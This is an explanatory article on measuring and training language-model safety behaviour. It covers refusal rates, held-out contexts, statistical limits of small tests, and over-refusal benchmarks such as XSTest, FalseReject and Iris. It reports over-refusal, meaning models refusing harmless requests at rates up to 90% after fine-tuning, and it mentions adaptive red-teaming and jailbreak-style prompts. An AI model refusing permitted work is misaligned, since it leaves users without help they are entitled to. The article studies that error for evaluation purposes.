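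Refusals can closely follow the wording of the training examples. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, researchers fine-tuned a Llama 3 model on refusals of harmful requests mixed with ordinary instructions. They then removed the harm from those same requests and tested the model on what was left. It refused 71% of these harmless versions, but only 45% after GPT-4o had reworded them loosely enough to lose some of the details. Refusals of harmful requests may also become less frequent as the wording changes.

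Keeping near-duplicates on the same side of the split, as in an audit, removes this error. It doesn't show whether the fix carries over to new contexts. For that, the developer has to keep out of training every example that involves a particular language, tool or disguise. The results might look like this (the figures are invented):

| Test requests | Failure rate before the fix | Failure rate after |
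|---|---|---|
| Reworded copies of training requests | 40% | 4% |
| New requests, same tools as in training | 40% | 12% |
| Tools that the training data lacked | 40% | 18% |
| Tools that the training data lacked, in Swahili | 45% | 41% |

Most of the improvement carried over to unfamiliar tools, but almost none carried over to Swahili. Reporting only the average failure rate after the fix, about 19%, would hide this difference.

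If the developer responds by adding Swahili examples to the training data, the next held-out test needs another language. Anthropic's models that trained on scenarios close to the test did worse outside those scenarios, so a good score in a familiar context is weak evidence about other contexts. Some outside testers try to prevent this familiarity. The security company Gray Swan, whose *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has reports on 78 model releases, keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data.

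Reporting the worst context separately is useful, but the worst of many small results will look bad partly by chance. If a model's true failure rate is 10% in each of 20 contexts, and the developer tests 50 requests per context, the worst context will typically show a failure rate of about 18%. The developer should retest the worst context with new requests before concluding that it is a real weakness.

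### How much a small test can show

A model that fails 3% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting through 100 independent tries without a failure (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048). A perfect score on 100 requests is therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate of up to about 3%. In general, the highest rate *p* that *n* tries without a failure still allow is:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n* when *n* is large

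| Independent tries without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test of the open model Beam on 110 fixed scenarios, ten in each of 11 harm categories, in which an agent is about to take a harmful action. Each scenario was run three times, and Beam never took the action. If all 330 runs were independent, the true rate of harmful actions could still be as high as 0.9%, at 95% confidence. Counting each scenario only once is safer and raises that limit to 2.7%. For a single category, with ten scenarios, the limit is 26%.

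These limits apply only to scenarios of the same kind. Reflection also had another model play a malicious user, who began with a legitimate task and then pursued a harmful aim for up to 15 turns, adapting to the agent's replies. Beam's failure rate in these tests was 14.5%. Eight of the 13 models compared had no failures in the fixed scenarios but had failure rates of 4.4% to 37.0% against the adaptive user, a weakness that a larger set of fixed scenarios would not have revealed. The adaptive tests were scored strictly, though, since one practical step towards the harmful aim could count as a failure even if the model refused later.

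Running the same request several times adds less information than testing new requests. According to 凤凰网科技's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report, the evaluation company Arena took 735 harmful requests from real conversations and gave each one five times to 15 open models acting as agents. The weakest model, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, helped in 44.2% of runs. If every run had independently had that chance of failure, the model would have helped at least once with about 95% of the requests, but it did so with 68.3%. Its failures were concentrated on certain requests, so its 3,675 runs give considerably less information than 3,675 different requests would.

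The repeated runs do show what happens when someone keeps trying. Across the 15 models, the average failure rate was about 15% for a single run and 28.8% over five runs. A developer should report both rates, because people who want harmful help can usually ask again.

### Pairing harmful tests with harmless ones

A model that refused everything would pass every test described so far. To detect over-refusal, the developer pairs each harmful request with a harmless one in the same context. If the harmful request is from a student asking an agent to secretly change a grade, the harmless one could be from a teacher with a valid approval number asking an agent with the same tools to correct a grade.

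The harmless tests need to match the harmful ones in context as well as topic. Suppose the harmful tests involve tools and the harmless ones are ordinary chats. A model that refuses whenever tools are present would get a perfect score on the harmful tests and could still answer nearly all the harmless ones, although it would be useless as an agent.

*XSTest* (Röttger and colleagues, 2024), an early test of this kind, uses 450 prompts to contrast harmless requests that sound dangerous with unsafe ones that look similar. The Stanford AIMS Lab, which publishes models' results on the test, now marks it as saturated, meaning that models score too high for it to distinguish them. Scale AI's *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) is harder. It has 500 adversarial prompts, written by experts, about threats to national security and public safety. Each prompt has its own questions for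 judging the answer and a harmless counterpart.

### How harmless phrases come to cause refusals

Over-refusal can come from the same narrow data that leaves coverage gaps. A harmful request usually contains many harmless words. A request for a fake customer testimonial may include "can you help me" and "create a video", and training pairs the whole request with a refusal. If too few harmless requests in the data contain the same phrases, the model can learn to refuse because of them.

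*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* calls the harmless parts of harmful training requests "refusal triggers", as distinct from openly negative cues such as "steal". The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite each harmful training request to keep only its harmless content, then checked that GPT-4o would answer the result. After they fine-tuned the Llama 3 model on refusals alone, it refused all of the rewritten requests, up from 4% before. In a Llama 2 model, the harmless requests it refused had internal activations closer to those of the triggers than those it answered did.

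The remedy is to put the triggers back into the training data with helpful answers. The researchers compared 248 such examples with about 22,000 ordinary instructions from a public dataset, Alpaca. These are averages over three sets of harmful requests and five sets of harmless ones:

| Model and harmless training data | Failure rate | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, before fine-tuning | 83% | 7% |
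| Llama 3, ordinary instructions | 0.5% | 90% |
| Llama 3, refusal triggers with answers | 4% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5, before fine-tuning | 86% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5, ordinary instructions | 0.3% | 67% |
| Qwen2.5, refusal triggers with answers | 3% | 28% |

A few hundred well-matched harmless examples reduced over-refusal far more than thousands of unrelated ones. The Llama model refused 96% of a set of school maths problems when trained with ordinary instructions, but only 1% when trained with the triggers. The triggers helped much less on harmless prompts that look harmful. On one such set, the Llama model still refused 56% and the Qwen model 75%. The paper's text states that over-refusal fell below its original level, but its results show that it rose on nearly every set.

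Both models lacked their usual safeguards, and the researchers detected refusals by searching for set phrases. The large difference between the two kinds of harmless data is more reliable than the exact rates, which may not apply to a commercial model that already has safety training.

#### FalseReject

Developers can also generate harmless examples that some current models refuse. For *FalseReject*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) built a set of 16,000 prompts in 44 categories. A model first extracted people, places, objects and concepts from harmful prompts in existing datasets. A second model used these to write requests that looked harmful but were not, and a third judged whether they were safe. The pipeline kept a prompt only if at least one of several other models refused it and a final check found it harmless. People then reviewed the 1,100 prompts in the test set.

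In tests of 29 models, GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet fully answered fewer than half of the prompts, while DeepSeek-R1 answered 88%. Ordinary users would be refused far less often than these figures suggest, because the pipeline had selected for prompts that models refuse. Some of the prompts are closer to dual-use than harmless. Reviewers accepted these if a model could answer them safely given enough context, so a cautious answer may be better than a full one.

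Zhang and colleagues allow for this by separating refusals, safe partial answers and full answers, and they accept partial answers to both harmful and harmless prompts. Their training answers also take this approach by identifying a safe and an unsafe reading of the question, responding to the safe one in detail and explaining the concern about the other. Fine-tuning on these answers substantially reduced over-refusal without making the models less safe overall. But the training and test prompts came from the same pipeline, so the improvement on the FalseReject test could be larger than it would be on real users' questions.

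#### Alternating harmful and harmless examples

Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, tested the effect of adding harmless examples while keeping the harmful ones the same. They had two Llama models answer each of 5,000 harmful WildJailbreak prompts 64 times, and kept the prompts on which a model failed only some of the time. They fine-tuned each model on its own safe answers to the hardest half of these prompts. In another version, they alternated the same examples one-to-one with harmless prompts written like jailbreaks, such as an elaborate role play with an innocent question.

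| Model and training | Failure rate, WildJailbreak | Failure rate, WildGuardMix | Over-refusal, jailbreak-like | Over-refusal, plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, original | 11.5% | 3.2% | 22% | 5% |
| 8B, harmful examples only | 2.1% | 0.3% | 84% | 32% |
| 8B, alternating | 5.1% | 2.9% | 49% | 14% |
| 3B, original | 20.1% | 6.5% | 14% | 5% |
| 3B, harmful examples only | 1.1% | 0.0% | 90% | 55% |
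| 3B, alternating | 3.4% | 1.8% | 66% | 19% |

Training only on harmful examples nearly eliminated failures, but the models began refusing most prompts that looked like a jailbreak. Alternating harmful and harmless examples reduced this problem and kept much of the safety gain on WildJailbreak, but over-refusal was still at least twice as high as in the original models. Training on ordinary harmless prompts, as a control, raised over-refusal by at most ten points, so fine-tuning alone does not explain the increase.

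The results also show why tests should come from more than one source. After alternating training, the 8B model's failure rate fell by more than half on WildJailbreak, the source of its training prompts, but barely changed on WildGuardMix. When Gupta and colleagues used a random half of the harmful prompts instead of the hardest half, the 8B model refused fewer harmless jailbreak-like prompts (30%), but its failure rate on WildGuardMix rose from the original 3.2% to 4.4%.

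### How current evaluations report both errors

Reflection's evaluation of Beam, called Iris, grades requests in four steps instead of two. The examples below are invented.

| Grade | Example | Right response | How often Beam gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly harmless | "Who repairs damaged stop signs?" | Answer or ask for clarification | 87.7% |
| Grey area, harmless | "What tools cut through a steel signpost?" | Answer or ask for clarification | 70.8% |
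| Grey area, harmful | "For my novel, how would a thief take a stop sign unnoticed?" | Refuse or redirect | 83.4% |
| Clearly harmful | "How do I steal a stop sign for my bedroom wall?" | Refuse or redirect | 94.7% |

Overall, Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and answered 81.5% of harmless ones. The four grades are more informative because they show that Beam makes both errors, answering harmful requests and not answering harmless ones, mainly in the grey area. The scoring probably understates Beam's safety, since an answer to a harmful request counts as a failure even if it leaves out the dangerous details.

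Another weakness is that Beam's refusal rate was lowest for one of the most serious harms, biological weapons, at 83.3%. It was highest for sexual content, at 96.0%. Each category has between 70 and 150 harmful messages, which gives a margin of error of at least six points. That margin is too wide to rank categories with similar rates, but it does separate these two.

Harmless requests on sensitive topics are also a hard test of over-refusal. Beam refused 2.3% of 100,000 English, single-message prompts from WildChat and redirected another 1.1%, rates similar to those of other open models. Some of those refusals may have been correct, because a few harmful prompts probably remained in the sample.

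Iris covers a fairly wide range of contexts. People wrote the 1,500 chat conversations, about half of which are adversarial and 40% of which have several turns. Reflection also ran the tests with web search and with hostile developer instructions, and the instructions seemed to weaken refusals more than search did. But the multi-turn chats average only three turns, and Reflection does not break down the results by language or cover remembered personal details. The agent tests leave out hacking and biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, which Reflection assessed separately.

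Iris is not a held-out test for Beam either. Reflection wrote Iris, ran it throughout safety training to find regressions, and used it in release decisions. Reflection also rewarded Beam during reinforcement learning with a judge that followed scoring rules similar to Iris's. Beam had the highest refusal rate on harmful requests among the open models compared, but some of that lead could come from developing Beam with Iris and training it on similar scoring rules.

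#### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

*Toward a safer future* (2026), from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, combines five tests into an index. The tests include versions of Iris and FORTRESS and the firm's own test of common adversarial techniques. The index is a weighted average of how often a model refuses harmful requests and how often it answers harmless ones about the same kinds of harm, with more weight on refusals.

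Such a score can hide the balance between the two errors. If refusals counted twice as much as answers, a model that refused 95% of harmful requests and answered 60% of harmless ones would score 83.3. So would a model that refused 80% and answered 90%, though a developer might reasonably want only one of them. Combining several tests doesn't necessarily make the score more reliable. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues) analyses eight safety benchmarks across 192 models and argues that aggregate scores are hard to trust, partly because benchmarks duplicate one another.

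The index starts with harms that nearly everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use, such as child safety harms. This makes the right response clearer, but it leaves out much of the grey area where Beam made most of its errors. Artificial Analysis has also postponed coverage of malicious tool calls, manipulation and bias to later versions. The current index therefore helps little in choosing a model for a coding agent.

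Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their companies' own services and open models without separate safety filters, so a closed model's score may partly reflect its filters.

### What developers should publish

Reflection discloses more about its safety data than most developers do. Safety examples made up 1.6% of the imitation data for the model that taught Beam safe behaviour, and the reinforcement learning that followed used one harmless task for every five harmful ones. For outsiders to judge contextual coverage, a developer should publish:

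- the number of safety examples in each context, after filtering, with separate counts for wording, language, length of conversation, system prompts and tools
- the source and date of the real requests used for comparison, and which kinds of use that sample leaves out
- the contexts held out of training, and how the developer kept near-duplicates out of the test set
- failure and over-refusal rates side by side for each context, including the worst one, with the number of different requests and of attempts at each
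- results before and after the fix, along with those of a copy trained on the same amount of ordinary safety data
- whether the test covered the model alone or the whole product with its filters
- the contexts in which people use the product but the developer has not tested it
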